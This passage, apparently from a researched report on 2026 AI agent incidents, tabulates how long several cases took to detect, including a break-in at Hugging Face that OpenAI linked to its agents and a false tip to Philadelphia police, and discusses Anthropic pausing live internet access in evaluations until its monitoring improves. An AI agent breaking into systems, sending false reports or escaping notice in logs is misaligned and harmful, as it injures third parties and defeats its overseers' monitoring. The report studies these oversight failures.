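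| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked it to its agents | Nine days |
| Earliest case in Anthropic's July review | April | By 30 July | About three months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | About two months later, including the time taken to report it | About two months |

These dates are not exactly comparable, because some mark detection by one team, some mark detection by the people responsible, and others mark notification of the victim. But better record-keeping alone would not have shortened all the delays. Anthropic found its April case in logs it had already stored, and an OpenAI team saw the message board in May, about seven weeks before the security alert. Companies also need people or software to read the logs promptly, and a rule about whom to tell.

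Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic alone will decide when the monitoring is good enough, unless it first asks outsiders, such as the METR team now working inside the company, to test it.
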